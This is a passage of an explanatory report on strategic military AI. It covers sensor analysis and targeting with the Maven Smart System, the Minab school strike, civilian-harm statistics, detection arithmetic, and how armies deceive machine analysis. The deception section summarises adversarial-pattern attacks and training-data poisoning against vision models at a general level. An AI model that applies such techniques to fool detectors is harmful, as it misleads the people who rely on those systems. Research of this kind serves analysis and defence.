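# Strategic Military Uses of Advanced AI: Surveillance and Autonomous Manufacturing

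## What the two uses are and why they might come early

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for many purposes, including scheduling repairs, steering drones and sorting intelligence reports. Two uses bear directly on the balance of power between states. In surveillance, AI analyses images, radar returns and intercepted signals, which armed forces gather in larger quantities than people can study. In autonomous manufacturing, AI plans weapons production, and machines carry it out with little or no human labour. Analysts often expect both uses to arrive early in the development of advanced AI, meaning AI that can do much of the cognitive work of skilled people. The term covers systems from today's leading models to those that match people at all cognitive work.

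Surveillance is part of what armed forces call ISR (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), the collection and analysis of data about an adversary. ISR supplies information for the kill chain, the steps from detecting a target to striking it and checking the result. For example, someone must notice a vehicle in an image, identify and locate it, decide whether to attack, launch a weapon and check whether it hit. Delay at any step gives the target time to move. Manufacturing contributes less directly, by determining how many sensors and weapons a state can put into the chain and how fast it can replace losses. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI developer OpenAI, sorts the effects of AI on statecraft into three groups: deterrence and the use of force, the resources behind national power, and a state's understanding of its surroundings.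 Surveillance affects the use of force and the understanding of surroundings, while manufacturing affects the resources.

### Too few analysts, too few workers

A drone that films around the clock needs three people on eight-hour shifts to watch its feed. A hundred such drones need three hundred people, before anyone compares one feed with another or with last month's. In *Overwatch Imaging’s ASO Software Integrates AI with Sensors* (Burgess, 2026), the chief executive of Overwatch Imaging said of the US Navy that "they collect a lot more data than they can look at", and that it sometimes doesn't collect data because it knows nobody could look at them. His company sells image-analysis software, so he has an interest in saying this, but *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield* (Davis, 2019), a study from a US nuclear weapons laboratory, described the same overload across the intelligence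 agencies.

The overload is partly a result of earlier automation. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) splits a decision into four parts: data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction here means filling in missing information, which includes identifying the object in a picture as well as forecasting. Industrial machinery automated action by moving forces and delivering fire from a distance, and digital electronics then automated data collection. People still did the prediction, and they could not keep up with the data. AI automates prediction too, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the strain to shift to judgment, where people decide what matters and what to do about it.

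A shortage of workers limits weapons production. A government can order more missiles in a day, but machinists, welders and engineers take years to train, and other industries compete for them. In September 2026 the trade outlet *Defense One* reported that RAND, a research institute that works largely for the US government, had found that the United States may lack the engineers to rebuild its space assets in a future war. Such shortages matter more if numbers decide wars. Another RAND study, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), lists mass, meaning large numbers of forces, among the things the US military should use AI to exploit. If machines did the work, a state could expand production without first finding more workers, though shortages of materials such as rocket fuel could still limit it.

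### Four conditions for early use

That a use would be valuable does not mean that it will come soon. Four conditions make an early arrival likely:

- The hardware exists. Software can spread quickly across equipment that armed forces already own, while a new satellite or factory takes years to build.
- Training data exist. A model learns to recognise a tank or a faulty weld from many examples, usually with the right answer attached.
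- Some error is tolerable. A new system makes mistakes, and armed forces can adopt it only where those mistakes cost less than the help is worth.
- A person can check the result. Checking catches errors, and it also shows commanders how far to trust the system.

Goldfarb and Lindsay use economics to reach a similar test. They sort military tasks by the supply of data and the difficulty of judgment, which is roughly how hard it is to specify in advance what counts as a good outcome. They expect full automation of many tasks where data are plentiful and the goal is clear, as in logistics, and expect people to keep the advantage where data are sparse and judgment is difficult, as in strategy. Intelligence work has plentiful data but difficult judgment, so they expect people and machines to share it. Their later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), warns that good data and clear judgment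 may be less available in war than in business.

Sensor analysis meets the conditions well. Satellites, drones and radars already send their output to computers, so militaries can start using AI to analyze it without new hardware. The demand is also old. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, note that people had eagerly sought machine analysis of ISR data and automatic target recognition for decades before the technology could deliver them. Davis calls object identification a natural starting point for military AI. Models can learn from years of archived imagery, though the supply is uneven. An archive may contain a million pictures of trucks but only a handful of the rare missile launcher, hidden under a net, that a commander wants to find.

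An analyst who doubts a detection can quickly check it by opening the image. American developers were already building on this around 1990. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of a Pentagon AI programme, describes RADIUS, a workstation that would call up an image and analyse it together with a human specialist. An earlier and more ambitious project, SCORPIUS, had aimed to replace the specialist. An analyst cannot easily check what the software missed, because that means searching all the images again.

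How much error armed forces can tolerate depends on what follows a detection. A false alarm, meaning a detection that does not correspond to a real target, takes an analyst only a glance to check, but it can kill bystanders if a weapon is fired in response. Goldfarb and Lindsay use targeting error as their example of automation risk, in which the goal is clear but the machine acts on poor data. In *Maven's dawn*, a study for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia. Civilian harm increased with the introduction of AI, and Shabibi found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. The timing alone does not prove that the software caused the increase, but it is a reason not to assume that machine detection makes strikes safer. Adoption has gone ahead anyway. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill,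 2026) reported that in October 2026 the Marine Corps opened the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled battle management system, to all its commands.

Production is harder to apply AI to, because it ends in physical work. A state can copy a trained image-reading model to every headquarters in an afternoon, but it has to build each robot, and a robot that drills aircraft panels needs new tools and tests before it can assemble missiles. There is also less data to learn from. Drawings and machine logs exist, but much of what an experienced welder knows is unrecorded, and a plant that makes small batches of many types has few examples of each. Errors can be serious, since a weak joint may go unnoticed through years of storage and then fail in use or injure the crew handling the weapon.

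Inspectors can help by measuring parts closely, and Davis noted in 2019 that AI already informed quality control in additive manufacturing, which builds objects layer by layer. A finished munition is harder to inspect because the only full test destroys it, so inspectors have to judge a batch from a sample.

The planning side of production looks much more like sensor analysis. Purchasing, scheduling and transport are logistical and administrative tasks, which Goldfarb and Lindsay consider the best candidates for automation. Roland and Shiman describe a precedent in DART, a tool for planning large military movements. Skilled planners had needed days or weeks to work out, mostly by hand, which ships and aircraft should carry what and by which route. DART cut this to hours, and in 1990 the US military used it to plan the move of VII Corps, a large army formation, from Europe to the Persian Gulf.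 AI should therefore come into use in production planning well before it replaces the workers on the factory floor.

Production has an advantage that the four conditions don't cover, which is that nobody disguises the steel a factory cuts. An army under surveillance hides, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever adversary to change any problem that AI becomes good at solving. A lead in sensor analysis may therefore come first but not last as long as a lead in production.

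Cyber operations, which attack or defend computer systems, fit the conditions at least as well as sensor analysis does. The work needs only computers, and public code provides many examples. Attackers can practice on a copy of the target, where repeated failures do little harm, and they can see immediately whether an intrusion worked. Mistakes on a live network are more serious because they can alert the defender or damage systems that weren't targets.

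Advice to commanders is the weakest candidate. It needs little hardware, but wars are few and unlike one another, a bad decision can be ruinous, and nobody can rerun a war to see whether different advice would have done better. Geist and Lohn still thought it reasonable to expect that by 2040 an AI could advise on some aspects of nuclear escalation. Some experts at their 2017 workshops wanted to keep such questions under strict human control, while others considered that unrealistic. Many also feared that an adversary could hack even a very capable AI adviser or manipulate its inputs. Today's language models can already draft a plan and argue for it, which Goldfarb and Lindsay did not foresee when they described AI as prediction, so leaders may well consult them early. They may be slower to rely on the answers, because good strategic advice is hard to tell from advice that merely sounds good.

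### Precedents from the 1980s

Soviet theorists had been discussing a coming revolution in warfare since the mid-1970s, according to *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, a study by the think tank CSBA, and by the 1980s they called its central element the reconnaissance-strike complex. Vego (1990), in *Recce-Strike Complexes in Soviet Theory and Practice*, gives the Soviet definition, a unified automated system for using precise, long-range weapons. It combined reconnaissance and guidance equipment, a mobile control centre, weapons and a means of locating itself. Under older practice, troops scouted a target before planning the attack and again just before the strike, and tank units could move in between. The complex would detect and strike a target in one sequence, in principle within six to ten minutes. FitzGerald (1986), in *Marshal Ogarkov on Modern War*, records that Marshal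 Nikolai Ogarkov, then chief of the Soviet General Staff, said in 1984 that technical progress was making conventional weapons almost as effective as weapons of mass destruction. The Soviet writers took their published examples from American projects. Andrew Marshall, the longtime head of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, recalled in his foreword to Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002) that Soviet theorists were working out the long-term consequences of this technology while the Americans were merely building it. His office concluded that further American investment would usefully deepen Soviet worries. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the performance of such systems against Iraq in the Gulf War drew wider attention to the idea.

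American researchers also tried to apply computers to the planning of nuclear war. Work on the Survivable, Adaptive Planning Experiment (SAPE) began in 1988, and by March 1990 it was part of the Strategic Computing programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to Roland and Shiman, its designers wanted to cut the time needed to revise the American master plan for nuclear war from a typical eighteen months to three days. They also wanted to cut the time needed to assign new targets to strategic weapons from eight hours to three minutes, so that commanders could retarget during an enemy attack. Geist and Lohn write that the planners hoped to hit the Soviet Union's mobile launchers, vehicles that carry and fire missiles and survive by moving and hiding. Expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists, would turn reconnaissance data into nuclear target plans,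 and crews in B-2 bombers would carry them out. The software would not control the weapons. Geist and Lohn judge that such applications were hard to achieve with twentieth-century AI. The project also fits the four conditions badly, because nobody had data from a nuclear war, a wrong target could be catastrophic, and three minutes left a person little time to check anything.

### Secure second strike and counterforce

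Planners wanted to find mobile launchers because nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that survive an attack. A state has a secure second strike if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. When two rivals both have one, each must expect to be destroyed if it launches an all-out attack, a condition known as mutual assured destruction. A counterforce attack targets an adversary's military forces, here its nuclear weapons, rather than its cities. To escape retaliation this way, a state must destroy almost all of those weapons, since an attack that destroys 95 of 100 launchers leaves five that can still fire. Ogarkov thought this impossible because the superpowers had too many nuclear weapons of too many kinds for one strike to destroy. As Geist and Lohn explain, improvements in accuracy long ago made missiles in fixed silos vulnerable, so the United States, Russia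 and China put weapons on submarines and mobile launchers, which an attacker must first find. Better ISR threatens that protection, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes a growing ability among the major powers to destroy such moving targets. Even before that ability is complete, Geist and Lohn argue, a state that fears for its launchers may give way in a crisis or prepare to fire while an attack is still on its way, which makes an accidental nuclear war more likely.

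## How AI turns sensor data into targets

The best-documented use of AI in a kill chain is the US military's Maven Smart System, a software platform on which staff can find a target, choose a weapon, order the strike and watch the result. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, starting with the analysis of drone video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over as the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on official demonstrations, press reports and some of Palantir's unpublished documents. Most public information about the system comes from the people who run or sell it.

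### From sensor to strike

The platform first collects data from drones, satellites, ground radars, intercepted signals and written reports. Synthetic aperture radar forms images of the ground through cloud and at night, filling gaps that cameras leave. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on Project Maven. CSIS, which cites her figure, says industry sources report that the number has since grown significantly. Before Maven, many of these sensors used incompatible formats, and analysts compared the output of separate terminals, sometimes on paper. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalled in March 2026 that staff had spent 97% of their time gathering the data and 3% analysing them.

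Computer-vision models trained on labelled examples then search the images for objects. A model draws a box around each object it finds and gives it a label and a confidence score. Someone must set the minimum score for a box to count as a detection. A lower threshold finds more of the real targets but also produces more false alarms. In Maven, the detections appear as yellow boxes on live video or satellite images. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery, so without machine detection nobody would look at most of the images.

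Once software has detected an object in an image, it works out the object's location on the ground from the sensor's position, the direction the sensor was pointing and the height of the terrain. An error in any of these shifts the result. Location matters for strikes, because many weapons fly to coordinates, and for data fusion, which combines reports from different sensors into one estimate of what is where. Suppose a radar picks up a large vehicle at a crossroads, and five minutes later a drone films a truck two kilometres down the road. The software has to judge whether these are the same vehicle. Wrongly merging the two reports removes a real vehicle from the map, while wrongly separating them adds one that does not exist. Maven shows the fused data on a single map, along with the positions of friendly forces and civilians.

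A person then validates the detection by accepting or correcting the machine's label. A second look at the image may show that a supposed launcher is a crane, but it may not show who is driving a car. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes how Project Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, after which the ground commander called in an attack. The survivor said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died and he lost an arm. The military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If his account is correct, the error was in judging the vehicle hostile, since the software had correctly detected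 a vehicle.

Once staff have approved a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons for the strike. The user can compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, and order the attack from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that these steps had previously required eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. After the strike, the user watches the site through the same sensors to assess the damage. This assessment is a poor guide to civilian harm because people under a collapsed roof are hard to see from above.

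### What language models add

Computer-vision models do a narrow job, such as marking every truck in a picture. Large language models, which learn from broad collections of text and code, summarise intelligence reports, draft possible courses of action and let staff question the platform in ordinary language. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, told Manson that these models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. For example, a list of a truck's appearances may show that it stops at the same warehouse every few nights, which a single image can't show. Officials must also check what an ally may see before sharing intelligence with it, and Maven includes a language-model tool that searches the relevant policies.

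Anthropic's Claude supplied these functions in the 2026 war with Iran, although a contract dispute with the Pentagon put its future in the Maven platform in doubt. Claude is one part of Maven, so Defense One (2026) considered it misleading that some news reports presented the chatbot as the system that chose the targets.

An anonymous official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had added a fivefold increase. One official's estimate is weak evidence, and speed is easier to assess than the quality of the output. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, told PBS that earlier military models had a specific task and specific data to learn it from, while the general models now in use do not. Testers can score a vehicle detector against images where the vehicles' locations are already known, but they cannot score a proposed course of action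 that way.

### What the official figures measure

According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. The smaller cell was tested in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. The gap in staffing is so large that Maven probably does save labour, but the comparison is between an exercise and a war. CSIS also gives no error rate for either cell, so the smaller one may have made more mistakes or fewer.

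CSIS credits Maven with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what had been possible before. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, Stanley put the total for the air campaign at 13,000 targets in 38 days, which averages about 340 a day. The White House published a similar total on 8 April. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* lists the main categories in the White House total as more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. The White House described all the targets as legitimate, but *The New York Times* and other outlets reported visible destruction at civilian sites.

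These are counts of targets struck, and the software did not necessarily find them. Many were fixed sites that the United States had known about for years. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former military leaders who said that Central Command keeps a target list compiled over decades and that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both accounts could be true if the software mostly selected and ranked entries from the existing list. The pace of strikes also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were in the region and how long planners had prepared, so the tenfold increase does not measure the effect of the software alone.

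James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, told a conference in September 2026 that more than 100,000 people were using Maven, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). During the war, daily use of its language models peaked at about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of words that such models read and write. Breaking Defense says a heavy civilian user consumes up to 250,000 tokens a day, so the peak equals the daily use of at least 80,000 such users. Computing power has become a limit, and Mazol said the Pentagon cannot use commercial data centres to train models on classified data. These figures do not show that Maven's output is correct, since people may adopt a tool because it is convenient or because their headquarters has told them to.

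There are few outside measurements by comparison. In April 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the Pentagon's wider effort to link its sensors and commanders, of which Maven is now a core component. It found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the effort and had not set concrete goals for tracking progress. Without such goals, officials can report that the system is fast and popular, but not whether it has met a standard.

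### Tests of accuracy

Public tests give some idea of how well machines recognise objects from above. GEOBench-VLM, a benchmark released in late 2024, tested general-purpose models that handle both pictures and text on multiple-choice questions about satellite and aerial images. The best model answered about 40% correctly, roughly double the score from guessing. This result is weak evidence of what Maven can do today, because several generations of models have followed since then and a specialised military detector is a different kind of system.

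In 2024, Bloomberg published Pentagon data on Project Maven's models. According to Military Times, the data showed that the models identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time, so they still got roughly one identification in six wrong. CSIS writes that the platform's performance has improved dramatically since 2024, but gives no new accuracy rate.

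A model can test well and still fail on images unlike those it was trained on, as happened in an Air Force experiment that Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021. The developers had trained the model to find a single missile in images taken at a slant. When the Air Force gave it images taken from nearly overhead, with several missiles in view, it was right about a quarter of the time, while its confidence scores implied 90% accuracy. An analyst who relied on those scores would usually have trusted the model even when it was wrong. Project Maven's first models were also unreliable in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, where Manson's book puts their accuracy below 30%, and at times below 10%.

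### Why rare targets are hard to find

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if its targets are rare. Imagine 100 missile launchers among a million vehicles, and a sensor that detects 95% of the launchers but mistakes 1% of the other vehicles for launchers. It will find 95 launchers. It will also flag 1% of the 999,900 other vehicles, which is 9,999 false alarms. Precision, the share of detections that are real targets, is then:

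95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than one detection in a hundred is a launcher. An analyst who spends a minute on each detection would need a week of nonstop work to check them all, and a launcher can move in far less time. If the same sensor and software were used on a column in which half the vehicles were launchers, 99% of detections would be launchers. A system's accuracy on a test set with many targets is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform when searching for a few.

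One remedy is to check every detection with a second sensor. If this sensor has the same error rates and its errors are independent of those of the first, it will confirm 95% of the 95 launchers, or about 90. It will also confirm 1% of the 9,999 false alarms, or about 100. Precision rises to:

90 ÷ (90 + 100) ≈ 47%

Requiring the second sensor to agree also misses five more launchers, so about ten of the original 100 now escape detection. Adding a third independent sensor would leave about 86 launchers and one false alarm. Each independent check multiplies the odds that a detection is real by the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, which here is 95. A single sensor would need a false alarm rate of about one in 95,000, instead of one in 100, to reach even 90% precision.

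Independence here means that vehicles that fooled the first sensor are no more likely than others to fool the second, which is often untrue. A long, heavy lorry with many axles may look like a launcher on both camera and radar. Two models trained on the same images tend to make the same mistakes, and an enemy may build decoys to deceive several sensors at once. If a fifth of the vehicles that fooled the first sensor also fool the second, about 2,000 false alarms survive the check, and precision is about 4% instead of 47%.

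The same problem arises with documents. Two intelligence reports that rely on the same old database entry count as a single piece of evidence. Fusion software that treats them as independent will calculate a higher confidence level than the evidence supports.

### Speed and judgement

CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" because the machine counts and sorts while people still validate its labels. Breaking Defense reports a related argument from Stanley that people and machines each make mistakes alone but can catch one another's errors when they work together. Critics doubt that human review works at high speed. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

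The most serious test came on 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that a US airstrike had hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, with two cruise missiles. The mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, though other counts are as high as 175. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the United States had long listed the site as one.

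Outdated data clearly contributed to the strike on the Iranian school. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. Walls and separate entrances apparently cut the school off from the base by 2017, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not linked to the main intelligence database. Erfan's headline goes further than the investigation, which lists reliance on AI as one of several causes.

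According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg's sources also said that Maven recommended the site, among others, for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Some expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence. Maven cut the work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in them, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Nobody has reported that Maven ordered or carried out the strike.

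People might well have made the same mistake without AI. The former military leaders who spoke to Semafor said that the compound was probably already on Central Command's list, and that people would have reviewed the targets in the day or two before the attack. American forces had made comparable errors before Maven was widely used. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites the 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. The Pentagon had also weakened its safeguards. Former personnel told ProPublica that it had eliminated about 90% of its work on preventing civilian harm and cut Central Command's team from ten people to one, then refilled a few posts for the Iran campaign. Bloomberg reported that no specialist from that programme assessed the school before the strike.

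So AI did not create the false record, and the public evidence does not show whether a slower process would have caught it. Speed may still have mattered, because a reviewer with time to look at a recent image could probably have verified that the school was separate from the compound. Amnesty International UK's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* notes that news media and other organisations quickly did so after the attack. The strike is good evidence that human validation is not a sufficient safeguard, since the error survived a human decision process. Palantir later gave Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, which suggests that software can help with this kind of error if designed to.

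The Pentagon's review may contain a fuller answer. Lawmakers were demanding its release by July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not published it in late October.

A single strike cannot show whether AI makes targeting more or less accurate in general. Shabibi's study of Somalia, published by both Airwars and *The Intercept* in November 2026, compares US strikes in the two years before Project Maven's software arrived there in December 2017 with those in the two years after. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes in the first period and 153 in the second, and its minimum count of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. Civilians were reported killed or injured in about one in seven strikes before the software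 arrived and more than one in five afterwards.

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of about 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The rest came from a rise in deaths per strike, to about 0.52. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly nine of 64 to a little over 30 of 153, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

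Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Around the same time, his administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes and the harm from each one, and so could Maven, which was intended partly to find more targets faster.

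A stronger study would compare strikes that used AI with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules. Outsiders cannot do this because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The military may not be able to either. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the military had "no way of knowing" whether specific airstrikes had involved AI. If that is true, nobody can yet support the claim that Maven protects civilians, which Palantir repeated in its response to the Somalia study, or the claim that it endangers them.

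Faster targeting could also increase total harm even if individual decisions get no worse. If one strike in a hundred hits the wrong target, 1,300 strikes produce 13 errors and 13,000 produce 130. Commanders who use AI to strike ten times as many targets would have to cut the error rate by 90% to keep the number of mistaken strikes the same.

### China's approach

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have a similar ambition. The government's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon, and Chinese military writers use the term "intelligentised warfare" for conflict that uses AI at every stage from sensing to command. According to the Pentagon's 2022 report on Chinese military power, the PLA had begun to discuss a core concept called multi-domain precision warfare. Networks of sensors and command systems would use large data sets and AI to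 find weak points in an adversary's forces, and units on land, at sea, in the air and elsewhere would strike them together. This approach gives priority to the few command posts or data links an opposing force depends on over the number of targets hit, which makes the problem of rare targets especially severe.

Chinese experts themselves are unsure that the PLA can do this. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found widespread concern about technical obstacles, including poor data and inadequate sensors and networks. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data of its own for training AI. Outsiders know much more about the PLA's doctrine than about how well its systems work.

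## How forces deceive machine analysis

Armed forces that expect an enemy search try to hide or mislead the searchers. Camouflage and dummy tanks are older than computers, and most tricks that fool software would also fool a human analyst. AI gives both sides new tools. The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* sums up AI's main use in war over the short to medium term as "find and fool". Machine learning picks objects out of clutter better and faster than people, but an enemy can mislead it in several ways.

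### Ways to interfere with the analysis

Concealment limits what sensors can collect. Nets, trees and buildings hide a vehicle from view. A crew can also move while no satellite is overhead, which is easier when the revisit time is long (the interval between observations of the same place). Each type of sensor requires its own concealment, since paint that blends into a field doesn't weaken a radar return. Jamming overwhelms a radar or a drone's data link with radio noise. It can cover a wide area, but it also reveals to the other side that someone there is jamming.

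If a sensor does record the vehicle, its owner can try to make the software mislabel it. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, examined patterns calculated to make a neural network misread an image. One such pattern, on a 3D-printed turtle, had led a vision model to label the turtle a rifle. The researchers attacked a small network that sorted everyday photographs into ten classes with 73% accuracy. An attacker with full knowledge of the network cut its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who knew neither its design nor its training images had to develop the patterns on a substitute network, and still cut accuracy to 18%.

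Zhang and colleagues nevertheless concluded that such attacks threaten military systems less than academic research implies. Their attacker edited the digital image directly, while an army has to paint or cover a real vehicle and must know a lot about the enemy's model. Ordinary methods are often cheaper and more effective. Once the finder notices an attack, it may need days or weeks to develop a countermeasure, but it can then install the new software within hours. The time it takes to notice an attack varies widely because it depends partly on luck and on how often people make spot checks.

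Decoys cause false alarms, so the people who review detections spend time on dummies. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) distinguishes deception that makes the enemy less certain from deception that makes the enemy certain of something false. A hundred dummy launchers scattered through a forest would create uncertainty, while one convincing fake headquarters would create a false belief.

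False signals can serve either purpose. Before an attack near the Ukrainian village of Lyptsi in December 2024, drones dropped speakers behind Russian lines, and the speakers played recordings of Ukrainian voices. The Strategy Bridge's *Sorting Through the Noise* describes ships whose reported locations were false. Such false reports can corrupt data fusion. Software that accepts them may show a unit where there is none, or match a fake report to a real vehicle and show that vehicle in the wrong place.

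An enemy can also corrupt the data itself. Kallenborn (2019), in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, points out that changing the labels on a rival's training images could damage every system that uses the resulting model. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) describes a hypothetical cyberattack on a supplier of commercial satellite images. The buyer cannot verify the images, underestimates the enemy force in one area and suffers heavy casualties there. Both methods require access to someone else's computers, and Zhang and colleagues note that an intruder with such access could also do more destructive things.

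### The argument that AI favours the hider

Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argued in *Military Deception* that AI might make hiding easier. In the 1990s, senior American officers had expected sensors and computers to expose the battlefield almost completely, and Admiral Bill Owens predicted that commanders would "see everything of military significance in the combat zone". Geist and Blumenthal wrote that armies had always planned deception haphazardly, and they compared British planners in the Second World War to students preparing a hoax. They argued that software, which they called a "fog of war machine", could plan deception systematically.

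Edward Geist developed the idea in his book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023). According to Karadeniz's 2025 review, which has the same title, Geist's machines combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception. Burdette and his co-authors took up the idea in their January 2026 RAND study, as part of an analysis of hiding versus finding. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the software would direct swarms of decoys, time troop movements to gaps in satellite coverage, and generate fake radio traffic. It would sometimes reveal real forces on purpose, so that the enemy could not safely dismiss what it found. Burdette recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI in deception. Geist and Blumenthal also worked at RAND, so these works are better read as one developing argument than as separate confirmations.

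The argument depends partly on the hider knowing more than the finder. An army can photograph its own launchers from every angle and in all weathers, then test disguises against its own detection software. The finder has to build its software from limited data, which the hider may have planted. But the hider rarely learns whether a disguise worked. Ryan and Singer list ten maxims of deception from a 1981 CIA research project, including that accurate feedback makes success more likely. Without feedback, a hider may keep using a trick that the enemy saw through months ago.

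*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) explains two further reasons, from Geist's book, why more data may not help the finder. One is that some of the data will be false. Analysts need a theory of which reports to ignore, but they cannot simply derive it from the reports, because any report they use as a check could also be false.

Analysts usually catch deceptions by comparing sources that the enemy does not control. According to a CIA maxim, deception gets harder as the victim gains more channels of information, although a story is more believable if the deceiver controls several of them. Zhang and colleagues also found that combining different kinds of sensor reduces the risk from attacks on image recognition. So a second camera pointed at the same dummy adds little, but an intercepted order or an agent at the depot could expose it.

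Geist's other reason is computational. If two sensors each report ten vehicles, software must decide which reports describe the same vehicle, and there are 3,628,800 possible pairings. Efficient methods can find the best one without trying them all. But when three or more sets of reports have to be matched, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. In the worst cases, the time needed grows extremely fast with the number of reports. An additional sensor rules out some false pictures of the battlefield but also adds to the computation.

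Lin gives two reasons why the finder may still succeed. The result concerns the worst case, and typical cases may be much easier. Software can also look for an answer that is close to the best one, which often takes far less computing. Work on another NP-hard problem, the travelling salesman problem, supports him. The task is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, and in 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points without testing every route. Loss and Johnson (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?*, calculate that with only 120 cities, a computer with as many processors as there are atoms in the universe would need longer than the universe's age, but their calculation applies only to testing every route.

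An enemy might deliberately create hard cases, so the computational argument has some merit, but the argument from missing information is stronger. If a dummy and a launcher give identical readings on every sensor, no amount of computing can tell them apart. ScienceBlog reports that, according to the RAND study, even a superintelligent AI could not analyse information it does not have.

### What a decoy is worth

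The case for the hider also assumes that deception is cheap compared with finding. Consider 100 real launchers and 900 decoys. If the finder cannot tell them apart, one aim point in ten is real:

100 ÷ (100 + 900) = 10%

Now suppose the finder's software rejects 90% of the decoys and keeps every real launcher. Ninety decoys remain on the list, and precision rises to:

100 ÷ (100 + 90) ≈ 53%

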